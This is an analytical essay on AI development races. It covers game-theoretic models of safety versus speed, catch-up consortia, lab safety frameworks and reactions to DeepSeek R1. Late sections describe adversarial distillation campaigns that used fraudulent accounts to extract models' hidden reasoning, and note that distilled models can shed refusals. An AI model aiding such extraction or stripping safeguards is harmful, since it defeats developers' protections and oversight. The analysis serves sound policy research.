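Whether rivals are safer knowing each other's capabilities also depends on *m*. Competitors can relax if they learn they are far apart, but they cut safety sharply if they learn they are close. In the simulations by Emery-Xu and colleagues, with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge was safer than private knowledge when *m* was below about 6 and more dangerous when it was above. Armstrong and colleagues had found that information could be dangerous, but they assumed that the higher-scoring competitor always wins.

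Cold War history offers examples of both effects. The United States gave its satellite programme low priority until the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in October 1957. It then hurried and launched its own satellite less than four months later. In the missile race, Soviet leaders exaggerated their strength and the US Air Force believed them. The United States had built 40 intercontinental missiles by 1961 and then learned that the Soviet Union had only 4. Accurate information might have calmed that race.

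Published test scores can therefore reassure a leader that a much-publicised consortium is still far behind, or show that the consortium is about to catch up.

### Cheap compute for followers

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, ask what happens when compute becomes cheaper, as Amp hopes to make it for its members. Developers buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. Each one's chance of winning is its share of everyone's total performance. More capable systems may also be harder to make safe. The equations are:

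performance = *B* × (compute spent on performance)^*β*

safety = *A* × (compute spent on safety)^*α* / performance^*θ*

Safety here means the odds of avoiding a disaster, so a value of 3 means a 75 per cent chance of avoiding one. The exponent *θ* measures how quickly safety gets harder as performance improves. Jensen and colleagues solved the model by computer for many values, so their findings are patterns in simulations, not general proofs.

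If a developer doubles both kinds of spending, its safety odds change by a factor of 2 to the power *α* − *θβ*, so they improve only when *θ* is below *α*/*β*. If *α* and *β* are both one half, the odds improve by 19 per cent when *θ* is 0.5 and fall by 16 per cent when *θ* is 1.5. In the simulations with identical developers, cheaper compute for everyone made the race safer only when *θ* was below the same threshold.

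Amp and Nvidia are mainly helping followers, so it matters who gets the discount. Jensen and colleagues compare a productive developer, which gets more performance from each chip, with a less productive one. If safety gets much harder as performance improves, a discount for the less productive developer is worse than the same discount for the productive one, because it narrows the gap between them and both spend less on safety. A larger head start lets the stronger developer spend more on safety. When *θ* is very high, the safest policy is to give no discount.

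If *θ* is low and every developer can cause a disaster, helping the follower is better, because a follower that falls further behind would cut corners on safety. If only the winner can cause a disaster, helping the stronger developer is better whenever *θ* is above −1. This condition holds in almost every plausible case, because it fails only if better performance makes safety much easier. The case for giving second-tier firms cheap compute therefore depends on weak followers being able to cause a disaster even when they lose.

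In the simulations, however, a very large discount for one developer pushed the chance of avoiding a disaster towards 100 per cent, because the rival could no longer compete and the winner had plenty of compute left for safety. Amp does almost the opposite by spreading moderate help over many startups.

Subsidising the most safety-conscious developer often fails in the model. Jensen and colleagues first define a safety-conscious developer as one that believes safety is hard to achieve. Helping it is reliably better than helping its rival only if the rival is far more complacent and no one but the winner can cause a disaster. They also define a safety-conscious developer as one that would suffer more from a disaster. Under many conditions it is then better to help the other developer, because the cautious one gives up less safety when its rival gets stronger. A funder that chose a consortium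 for its good intentions alone could make the race more dangerous.

### When a consortium adds another contender

Two models from 2026 treat firms as roughly equal, so they are more useful for studying the number of contenders than the gap between them. In the first, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find a critical market size above which firms race even though they expect the result to be bad for them. Below that size, firms expect to benefit from achieving highly capable general AI. Dziuda, a co-author, explains in UChicago Harris (2026) that a firm would suffer from a rival's catastrophe anyway, so it may as well try to win.

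Giving each firm more resources always brings the technology sooner, but the effect on risk reverses at the critical size. When there are few firms, extra resources may make the race safer because firms can spend more on safety as well as speed. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. A consortium that replaced several serious contenders with one would fit that advice, but the Nemotron Coalition does not, because its members keep their own models.

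Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, uses illustrative numbers to estimate the harm from an extra contender. Identical labs each choose what share of their compute to use for making AI more capable during a period of rapid progress. A lab that finishes early is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab ruins them all. Gan sets up the model so that three labs use half their compute this way and have a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, a figure that comes from a scenario and is not a forecast.

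| Labs | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

Labs race harder when there are more of them because each has more rivals to take the prize from and bears a smaller part of the danger it creates. The second reason depends on the assumption that, at a given research share, the industry's total danger stays the same however many labs there are. If each new lab adds its own danger, labs may each slow down as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in Gan's calculations.

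On these numbers, a consortium that becomes a fourth contender raises the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 81 per cent. If two of four existing contenders combine, the chance falls from 81 to 75 per cent. The change is modest because four labs already spend as much on research as the model allows.

Open publication has a much larger effect. If every lab published its capability findings at once, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace they would choose together. A consortium that shares findings only among its members would still be competing with the leaders. Even an open consortium would fall well short of Gan's ideal if the leaders used its work and kept their own secret.

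### A race with more than one decision

Fudenberg and Koh classify Armstrong's and Bueno de Mesquita's models as static because the firms in them make a single, final decision. In Gan's model, each lab also chooses one research share for the whole period. Real developers can change course after every release, and a follower that is desperate today may be more careful once it has caught up.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, model two states that can deploy a risky technology now or wait until they understand it better. If enmity is moderate or the follower is weak, the follower uses the risky technology only if it catches up, so catching up increases the danger. If enmity is high and the follower is fairly capable, it uses the technology even while it is behind, and catching up reduces the shared risk.

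Second-tier AI firms are capable followers, since the strongest trail the leaders by only three to six months. Their enmity is harder to judge, but rival companies probably hate losing less than hostile states do, because the loser can still sell products or find a buyer. If so, catching up would usually add to the danger. The opposite may be true of a startup that expects to go bankrupt unless it closes the gap, or of a developer whose government sees the race as a matter of national survival.

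*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports an experiment in which 338 people played a repeated race in pairs. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice moved them one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, and the player who was ahead at the end won 100 units. A winner who had made unsafe choices could suffer a setback and lose everything, with a maximum chance of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

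Over an average race of nine rounds, two players who always played safe would earn 59 units each. Someone who always played unsafe against a safe rival could expect about 109 units when the maximum risk was 10 per cent, but only 49 at 60 per cent and 12 at 90 per cent. Yet, contrary to a preregistered prediction, people played unsafe about as often at 90 per cent as at 60. Their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices.

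The finding that followers took more risks came from a later, exploratory analysis. It was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of that analysis, and it applied when both players had just played safe. The rival's last move was a better predictor of unsafe choices. Among players who were level and had just played safe themselves, the odds of an unsafe choice were nearly twice as high if the rival had just played unsafe. A consortium's behaviour might therefore affect the leader as much as its position does, and one that catches up by cutting corners could provoke the leader to cut corners too.

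Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated a population of many players who race in pairs and tend to copy whoever earns more. When the maximum risk was 10 per cent, players who were always unsafe took over. At 60 per cent, the most successful players began unsafe and then copied their rival's last move. At 90 per cent, they began safe and then copied their rival's last move. According to Bova and colleagues, firms in an earlier evolutionary model by Han and others often ignored safety norms if policy gave them no incentive to follow them. Jensen and colleagues add that in Han's model, taxes on unsafe development and subsidies for safe development could reduce the risk, but taxes could also hold back useful innovation.

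A serious limitation of the experiment is that a reckless player endangered only its own winnings, whereas people worry about AI races because one developer's mistake could harm everyone.

### Several winners, and danger from the losers

The original model has a single winner, which doesn't describe the AI market of 2026 very well. Three leaders sell competing models, and followers such as Moonshot and Mistral have customers too. If losing a round costs a firm only some sales, *e* is low. When *e* is 0.2, a leader that is 0.1 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.5, compared with 0.2 when *e* is 0.5. The single-winner assumption would be more realistic if a small lead let one developer automate its research and pull away from the rest.

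The assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster is harder to defend, because developers test and release powerful systems whether or not they are in first place. In the worked example, the second team chooses a safety level of 0.4 when it is 0.4 behind and 0.1 when it is 0.1 behind. Neither choice does any harm in the model, because the second team never finishes first. If both teams deployed their systems and the risks were independent, the chance of avoiding a disaster would be 32 per cent (0.8 × 0.4) with the distant follower and 2 per cent (0.2 × 0.1) with the close one.

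The teams would choose differently if they knew that both systems were dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues let overall safety depend partly on the loser's precautions and find that both sides then take less care. Each side's precautions still slow it down just as much, but they now do less to prevent a disaster. When neither side knows its capability, enmity is 0.9 and both sides' precautions count equally towards overall safety, each chooses a safety level 45 per cent lower than if only the winner's counted.

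If every developer can cause a disaster, a consortium that stays in third place adds a risk of its own when it builds and releases a powerful new model, even if no rival speeds up in response. In the original model, such a consortium has no effect because it can't threaten the leader.

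## Can catching up make it easier for everyone to slow down?

A follower that catches up can make the leader more willing to slow down if the leader expects the follower to slow down too once they are level. This follows from the model in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, in which going too fast can ruin both firms. Older models of patent races don't include this danger, and in most of them a closer follower makes both firms work harder.

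### When a follower gives up

A firm that is behind may quit. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) studies two firms competing for one patent. Each firm's chance of making the discovery grows with the time it has spent on research. The patent is valuable enough to pay for one firm's research but not for both.

In that setting, even a tiny head start decides the race. If both firms kept going, the leader would be the first to reach the point where it expects a profit even with a rival. It would certainly stay in from then on, and the follower would lose money. The follower foresees this, so it drops out at the start.

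A follower has more reason to stay in the race if it can jump ahead, which economists call leapfrogging. When research has two stages, a lucky follower may finish the first stage before a more experienced rival does. A follower can also leapfrog if the leader learns about the follower's progress only after a delay.

Fudenberg and colleagues illustrate the delay with a patent race that has a fixed number of steps. In each period a firm can take no steps, one step or two, and two steps cost more than twice as much as one. Neither firm sees the other's choice until the period ends. If both finish in the same period, the firm that went further wins, and a coin toss settles a tie. Suppose the patent is worth 100, one step costs 8, two steps cost 20, and the leader needs one more step.

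| Follower's position | What the leader does | What the follower does | Expected joint spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two or more steps behind | Takes one step | Quits | 8 |
| One step behind | Takes two steps 60% of the time, otherwise one | Takes two steps 24% of the time, otherwise quits | 20 |
| Level | Takes two steps | Takes two steps | 40 |

The percentages in the middle row make each firm indifferent between its options. The follower gives up 20 for a tie worth 50 that happens only if the leader takes a single step, so it breaks even when the leader does so 40 per cent of the time. The leader can guarantee 80 by taking two steps. A single step yields 92 if the follower quits and 42 if it doesn't, which averages 80 when the follower quits 76 per cent of the time.

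A consortium that rescues a firm about to quit could end a period when the leader was comfortable going slowly. xAI's decision to rent Anthropic a whole data centre looks a little like a follower putting less effort into catching up. If pooling had made catching up cheaper, xAI might have kept those chips for its own models.

### Why close rivals work hardest

Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, found that the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival, and that competition affects it in the first stage at most. But in the main model of *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987), where research progress depends partly on luck, the leader works harder than the follower, and effort increases as the gap shrinks. Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, likewise found that both firms intensify their research if the follower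 catches up.

Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, found evidence from real industries that innovation first rises and then falls as competition gets tougher. They explain this with a model in which competition encourages neck-and-neck firms to innovate but discourages firms that are behind. A firm that is level with a tough competitor earns little, so it has a lot to gain by pulling ahead. A firm that is behind gains less by drawing level, because it would then face the same tough competition.

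Aghion and colleagues tested the model on British firms' US patents, and the data fitted its predictions well. One prediction is that tougher competition leaves fewer firms neck and neck. A catch-up consortium works against this by making it cheaper to close the gap with the leaders. If it succeeds, the industry has more close rivals, which are the firms that competition pushes hardest to innovate.

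Patents measure innovation, though, and more innovation is usually welcome. These models do not include a firm that wants to slow down because it fears what it is building.

### A race in which a disaster ruins both firms

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms race with no finish line. Each chooses a speed between 0, a pause, and 1, its top speed, and can change it at any time. A firm's capability is the total of its past speeds, and each firm can see the other's. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed *g*, lower than the firms' top speed.

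There is no risk of disaster while the more capable firm is at or below the safety limit, the level of capability that safety knowledge can handle. Above the limit, the risk can grow the further the firm exceeds it. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

Developing at top speed makes a firm's profits grow at rate *a* and its rival's profits shrink at rate *b*, which is smaller than *a*. If two evenly matched firms both race, each firm's profits therefore grow at *a* − *b*. Development costs nothing, and the firms discount future profits at rate *r*.

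Suppose the two firms are level and exactly at the safety limit. If both hold to speed *g*, they stay at the limit and run no risk. For each unit of current profit, a firm's future profits are then worth:

pacing = 1 / [*r* − *g*(*a* − *b*)]

If both race, their profits grow faster but a disaster may end them. Fudenberg and Koh summarise that risk as an effective hazard *h*, the constant risk that would reduce the value of racing by the same amount:

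racing = 1 / [*r* − (*a* − *b*) + *h*]

Comparing the two formulas shows that pacing is worth at least as much as racing when *h* is at least (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*), the extra profit growth both firms would get by racing. Below this lower cutoff, no equilibrium of the kind studied here keeps them at the safe speed, because either firm can get the value of racing whatever the other does.

Above the upper cutoff, a firm would slow down even if its rival kept racing. A leader that slows to *g* alone gives up profit growth of (1 − *g*)*a*, and the rival's progress hurts it as much as before. If *h* is above (1 − *g*)*a*, avoiding the risk is worth more than the lost growth, so racing by both firms is no longer an equilibrium. Between the two cutoffs, racing and pacing are both equilibria.

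In the pacing equilibrium, the follower races until it catches up. A leader at the safety limit may wait for it by holding to speed *g*. A leader above the limit may stop completely, or race a little further and then stop. Once the firms are level at the limit, both hold to *g*. Neither gains by racing ahead, because the other would race to catch up, and the firm in front could keep its lead only by accepting the risk of disaster.

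### What the leader gains by waiting

Fudenberg and Koh work through a case where *a* is 2, *b* is 1, *g* is one half, *r* is 3 and the effective hazard is 0.9. The cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, so both equilibria exist. Two level firms each get 0.4 by pacing and 0.3448 by racing.

In the next case, the leader is at the safety limit and the follower is 0.1 behind. If the leader slows to half speed and the follower races, the follower catches up after 0.2 units of time. Until then, the leader's profits stay flat because its progress and the follower's cancel out. After discounting, this period has a value of 0.150 and everything after it has a weight of 0.549.

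If the follower keeps racing after catching up, the leader has to resume racing too. The leader's initial slowdown is then worth 0.150 + 0.549 × 0.3448, or 0.3396, which is less than the 0.3448 it would get by racing from the start. If the follower slows down after catching up, the leader's slowdown is worth 0.150 + 0.549 × 0.4, or 0.370. By slowing down, the leader therefore loses a little if the follower keeps racing and gains about five times as much if the follower slows down too.

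The next table repeats the calculation for other gaps. Racing from the start is worth 0.345 in every row. The last column gives the lowest probability of the follower slowing down at which waiting is worthwhile.

| Gap | Value of waiting if the follower then slows | Value of waiting if it keeps racing | Confidence the leader needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.344 | 0.335 | Waiting never pays |
| 0.2 | 0.353 | 0.337 | 48% |
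| 0.1 | 0.370 | 0.340 | 17% |
| 0.05 | 0.383 | 0.342 | 7% |

A smaller gap helps because the leader reaches the shared slow pace sooner. Fudenberg and Koh's diagram of the leader's choices shows the same pattern above the safety limit. At any given distance above it, narrowing the gap can switch the leader from racing to waiting but never the reverse.

A closer follower has the opposite effect in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where a leader that slows down may permanently lose the only prize. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader can respond if the follower breaks the bargain. More capability also always brings more profit in that model, so even a leader that is far ahead has a reason to hurry.

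### When closing the gap changes nothing

If both firms expect a race, they race however large or small the gap between them. The follower never catches up, because both have the same top speed. Closing the gap makes waiting more attractive to a leader that already trusts the follower, but it doesn't make the leader trust the follower.

The frontier may also be so far above the safety limit that safety knowledge would take a long time to catch up, and the existing models would remain dangerous throughout. In the worked case, even two firms that are level with each other keep racing once they are more than about 0.65 above the limit, a point they would reach after racing from the limit for 1.3 units of time. If the effective hazard is above the upper cutoff, however, a leader at the limit slows down no matter how far behind the follower is.

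Fudenberg and Koh don't say how long a unit of time is. If it were ten years, firms would discount profits at 30 per cent a year, the effective hazard would be 9 per cent a year and a gap of 0.1 would be one year. Strong second-tier firms, which trail by three to six months, would already be so close that the leader would need only 3 to 7 per cent confidence in them. These growth rates are far too low for today's AI companies, so the percentages are only illustrative. But they suggest that a strong follower might do more for pacing by credibly promising to slow down than by closing the last few months of the gap.

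Existing consortia give little reason to be confident that the followers would slow down after catching up. Amp's stated purpose is to maximise frontier output, and Nvidia sells more chips when everyone races. The leaders have publicly called for pacing, but the question here is how the followers would behave.

A consortium could also help by speeding up safety research. Fudenberg and Koh show that faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain and racing harder to sustain. At the worked case's underlying risk, raising *g* from 0.5 to about 0.66 would eliminate the racing equilibrium. But if the risk were low enough, racing would remain an equilibrium even if safety knowledge advanced almost as fast as the firms can advance.

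Firms can also cooperate without being safe. Fudenberg and Koh find an equilibrium in which two firms take turns, one racing while the other waits, if they are patient enough and the risk is moderate. Both earn more than they would by pacing, but they accept a risk of disaster. So an agreement that suits its members may not keep them within the safety limit.

### Why hidden progress makes pacing harder

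Everything so far assumes that each firm can see the other's capability, but real developers keep unreleased models private. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag between developing and deploying a model, and rivals see the model only at deployment.

A firm that secretly speeds up can build a lead during the lag before its rival finds out, and it keeps that lead once the rival starts racing too. The longer the lag, the more a firm gains by cheating. The table shows the longest lag at which pacing can last, for the same values of *a*, *b*, *g* and *r*, if the risk is constant whenever the frontier is above the safety limit.

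| Risk above the limit, per unit of time | Longest lag that pacing survives |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Pacing fails even without a lag |
| 0.55 | 0.04 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Any lag |

If a unit of time is again ten years, a lag of 0.04 is about five months and one of 0.61 is about six years. Secrecy therefore does the most damage when firms think the danger is only just large enough to justify pacing. This may also understate the problem, because in the formal model an AI system is harmless until its developer deploys it.

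In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh consider firms that can't restart after they stop. When the risk is high relative to profits, each firm wants to stop only if the other does. If they can't monitor each other well, they end up in a war of attrition, in which each holds out, hoping the other will stop first.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators could work inside AI companies and track models before release. To reassure a leader, a consortium would have to show its progress to outsiders as well as its own members, and it would need to see the leader's unreleased models in return.

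### Close rivals have less time to catch a cheat

A small gap between rivals makes a pause more attractive if everyone keeps to it, but it also makes cheating more dangerous. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that agree to pause AI development. The follower is six months behind and might secretly resume. If it does, the leader has to find out and restart before the follower overtakes it.

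In Gan's main example, the follower needs 12 months to reach the paused leader, twice its original lag. About four-fifths of its initial progress comes from copying the leader, and it has less left to copy as it gets closer. A follower that has as much compute as the leader and relies entirely on its own research needs only 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as deterring the first. Pooling compute would make a group of second-tier firms more like this second follower, even if their models were no better at first.

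The time available also shrinks during the pause, because both sides keep adding chips. In the main example, it falls from 12 months to 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two years. With the costs and benefits that Gan assumes, the agreement can last about 19 months. With equal compute, the agreement can't start unless monitoring gets cheaper, though halving its cost would be enough.

The example may overstate how much a company loses by being overtaken during a pause. It treats this as a decisive loss, although in Gan's simulation the leader still reaches the final milestone first. A company that loses the top position for a few months may keep most of its customers.

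### What changes with more firms, real costs and a dangerous follower

A consortium's one-time gain from pooling fits Fudenberg and Koh's model fairly well, because it narrows the gap without permanently raising the follower's top speed. Three of the model's simplifications matter more.

The model has only two firms, whereas a consortium in late 2026 would face three leaders. If Anthropic slowed down to wait for a consortium, OpenAI could pass it. Suppose slowing down is worthwhile for a firm only if three rivals also slow down, and each rival independently has a 60 per cent chance of doing so. The chance that all three slow down is about 22 per cent.

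In Gan's model of competing labs, the number of labs can affect whether the others slow down when one does. *N* labs start from equal positions, and one slows down slightly. The others slow down too if the commercial prize is worth more than *N*(*N* − 2) times what each lab would be worth without it, and speed up if it is worth less. With two labs the threshold is zero, so the other lab always slows down too. With three labs the threshold is three times a lab's worth without the prize, and with four it is eight times. A consortium that becomes a fourth contender could therefore make the others less likely to follow a lab that slows down.

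Development is also free in Fudenberg and Koh's model, so a follower never gives up. Real training runs are expensive, and in the 1983 patent-race model a follower that was too far behind quit, which let the leader develop slowly and cheaply. If a second-tier firm would otherwise leave the frontier, a consortium that keeps it there may mean that two firms have to trust each other to slow down, where a leader with no close rival could have slowed down alone. Costs can also favour restraint, since a firm that slows down saves money. Fudenberg and Koh's model leaves out both effects.

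Finally, only the most capable firm creates risk in the model, so the follower can race to catch up without endangering anyone. That assumption is plausible if the follower knows as much about safety as the leader, but much less so if it copies the leader's capabilities without its precautions. In Gan's simulation of two countries, the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader and creates a danger of its own once its models are capable enough.

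Slowing the leader can raise the risk of catastrophe if a follower keeps racing. Gan considers a rule that slows the leader whenever its monthly risk reaches a ceiling. Without a follower, the rule cuts the chance that the leader's own models cause a catastrophe from 75 to 65 per cent. With a follower racing, it raises the total chance of catastrophe from 80 to 97 per cent, because the follower catches up when both countries' models are already very capable.

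In an illustrative scenario, a 24-month joint pause leaves a 7 per cent chance of catastrophe if the danger ends as soon as either country completes its development, but a 79 per cent chance if each country's programme stays dangerous until that country has finished. The difference is large enough to make a consortium's own safety practices as important as its effect on the leader.

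## How do the leading labs respond when rivals close in?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all stated in writing that their precautions may depend on what other developers do. Anthropic's statement is the closest to the race models, because the company promises to hold back a dangerous model only while it is well ahead. The labs have sometimes hurried, but outsiders can trace few of those decisions to a particular rival. The labs' best-documented response to followers is trying to stop them from copying.

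### Safety promises that depend on rivals

A safety framework is a company's public plan for handling models that might be too dangerous to train or release. Anthropic's first framework, from 2023, committed it to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models, whatever its rivals did. Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and the company still listed it as current on 2 December.

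Anthropic blames a collective action problem for the change. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued with weak precautions, the least careful firms would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as PC Gamer reported. This is unusually direct evidence that competition changed a leader's safety policy. But Anthropic said the situation it was preparing for had not yet arisen, and it didn't single out followers over other leaders. The old promise was also weaker than it looked, because Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise it if other developers made no similar commitments.

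The new promises about delay cover only "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress. The table shows how those promises apply when a catch-up consortium is about to build such a model and when it is still far from doing so.

| Position of the consortium | What Anthropic promises |
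|---|---|
| Far behind, with no other rival close | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it has a significant lead |
| Close, and every close rival can show strong safety measures | To match or exceed those rivals' overall precautions, delaying if necessary |
| Close, and at least one close rival can't show strong safety measures | No promise to delay |

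In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader gradually cuts safety precautions as its lead shrinks. Anthropic's commitment to delay would end suddenly, once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Its second promise could then take effect if the consortium were careful, but a single careless rival would cancel it. That promise also requires strong evidence about rivals' precautions, which Anthropic expects it often won't have. A consortium that wanted Anthropic to stay bound would therefore have to let outsiders check its safety work.

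These promises are a minimum, and in April Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate. It also promises to try seriously to adopt any rival's safety measure that works much better than its own and costs no more, though it won't necessarily delay a model to do so. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund consider the new policy more honest about the limits on what one company can do, but they worry that other developers will use it to justify weakening their own commitments.

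Under a clause OpenAI added to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, the company "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism. If several companies adopted it, each could weaken its safeguards until they were only slightly stronger than the least careful company's, and only the test of overall risk would prevent this.

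Google DeepMind, in its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

A consortium could therefore affect each leader differently. It could free Anthropic from its promise to delay merely by getting close. OpenAI's clause would apply only if the consortium released something dangerous without adequate safeguards. That would most likely happen with an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads it can train the safeguards away.

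### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI pledged to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, and to help it instead. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years, with the details left to individual agreements.

In the race model, this promise lowers enmity. A company that expects to join the winner loses less by finishing second, so it has less reason to cut corners. The promise could also reassure a rival that fears being overtaken if it slows down.

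OpenAI has never publicly applied the clause. In late 2026 it was still competing with Anthropic, whose best models were about as capable as its own. OpenAI could argue that no rival is closer to success, and it decides for itself whether a rival is safety-conscious enough. The clause is least likely to take effect in a close race, where it would do the most good. A catch-up consortium would have to overtake or nearly overtake OpenAI before it could expect help.

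### What happened after DeepSeek's R1

The Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download, on 20 January 2025. R1 roughly matched o1, OpenAI's best publicly available reasoning model, on many mathematics and coding tests. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens (short pieces of text), while OpenAI charged $60 for o1. A week later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, praised R1 in a post on X and wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases".

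Altman's post is strong evidence that R1 made OpenAI want to move faster, but he didn't say which releases he meant. The obvious candidate is o3-mini, which OpenAI released on 31 January for 63 per cent less than its predecessor, o1-mini. R1 doesn't explain the release date, because Altman had announced on 17 January, three days before R1 appeared, that o3-mini would arrive in about two weeks. R1 may have influenced the price, but AI prices were already falling quickly.

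R1 probably did more to change OpenAI's position on open models. On the day OpenAI released o3-mini, Altman conceded that the company had been on the wrong side of history about them. OpenAI planned to release an open-weight model that summer, but in July Altman postponed it for more safety tests, even though Chinese firms were releasing strong open models at the time. He may have chosen to delay because a company can't recall an open model once people have downloaded it. The model came out in August.

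The best evidence of shorter testing is an April 2025 Financial Times report, in which people familiar with OpenAI's process said testers had days to examine some models, compared with several months in the past. They blamed pressure to release quickly and keep ahead of competitors. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient. Both explanations could be true. The insiders were describing competition in general, from Google, Meta and xAI as well as DeepSeek.

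OpenAI's reaction to Google later that year was more clearly tied to one rival. After Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, Altman declared a "code red" in an internal memo and postponed work on advertising and other products so that staff could improve ChatGPT. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. Fidji Simo, who ran its applications business, said the code red had helped but was not the reason for releasing the model that week. The memo is good evidence that a rival changed what OpenAI's staff worked on, but much weaker evidence that Gemini 3 brought the release forward. It provides no evidence about safety testing.

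All these cases involve a single company catching up. Leaders notice a close competitor and sometimes hurry because of it, roughly as the models predict. A consortium would probably provoke the same reaction if it produced an AI model that customers might choose instead. An announcement alone might not be enough, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have not publicly changed any release because of the Nemotron Coalition.

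### How leaders try to stop followers copying

A leader can also protect its position by making it harder for rivals to catch up. After DeepSeek released R1, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for stronger controls on exports of advanced chips to China. Since then the leaders have focused increasingly on preventing distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs.

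To distil a model, a developer sends it a great many questions and trains another model to imitate the answers. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body founded by the three leaders and Microsoft. Its brief *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) distinguishes authorised distillation from adversarial distillation, which the model's owner has not permitted.

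*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's models. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy customer could easily reach, so any one account might look harmless.

In September three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), published a joint advisory that added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the list of offenders. According to the agencies, DeepSeek used distillation to train R1 itself, and the Chinese firms spread their requests across several providers so that no single provider would notice.

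OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have begun sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect campaigns to copy their models, Bloomberg reported on 6 April in *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). If one company identifies a suspicious pattern, the others can look for it among their own customers. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, describes how the company stopped an operation that had begun by early July. The operators were trying to extract the model's protected reasoning, a record of how it works through a task, which OpenAI normally hides from users. A rival's model can learn far more from that record than from a final answer.

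It is clearer here than with release dates what the leaders are reacting to, because they name the rivals and describe the conduct. It is much less clear whether the barriers work. Moonshot appears on both lists, yet Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind the best closed models when Moonshot released it in November, seven months after the leaders' cooperation became public. Moonshot might have been even closer without the barriers, or it might depend less on distillation than the agencies imply by calling it the core of Chinese firms' development strategy.

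Anthropic also defends these barriers on safety grounds, arguing that a distilled model is unlikely to keep the original's protections against helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks. That is plausible, because a developer that wants a model's coding skill doesn't need to copy its refusals. But the barriers also protect Anthropic's revenue, so they would make sense for the company even if distilled models were safe.

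If the barriers did work, they might encourage more consortia. In Gan's example, a follower six months behind got about four-fifths of its initial progress from copying the leader. A second-tier firm that lost much of that help would have to do more of its own research, which would make sharing the cost with other firms more attractive.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

While building these barriers, the leaders began to call for slower development. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warned that AI might soon design its own successors without meaningful human help. The company thought slowing down would probably be good if the world could do it effectively. But it argued that everyone could be less safe if a slowdown "simply lets the least cautious actors catch up".

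Anthropic expected to slow or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did the same and everyone could verify it. Verification would be difficult because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and a firm that secretly continued could take the lead. Anthropic could pause alone immediately, but it thought this would mostly change who was in front. Its position resembles the pacing equilibrium in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where each firm holds back because it expects the other to. An agreement to pause would need to include strong followers, since a firm three months behind could take the lead during a fairly short pause.

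In July, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI research, and noted that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. One signatory was John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, which belongs to the Nemotron Coalition. He also wanted companies to start designing such arrangements voluntarily. His signature doesn't commit his employer, but it shows that at least one senior figure at a second-tier firm supports pacing.

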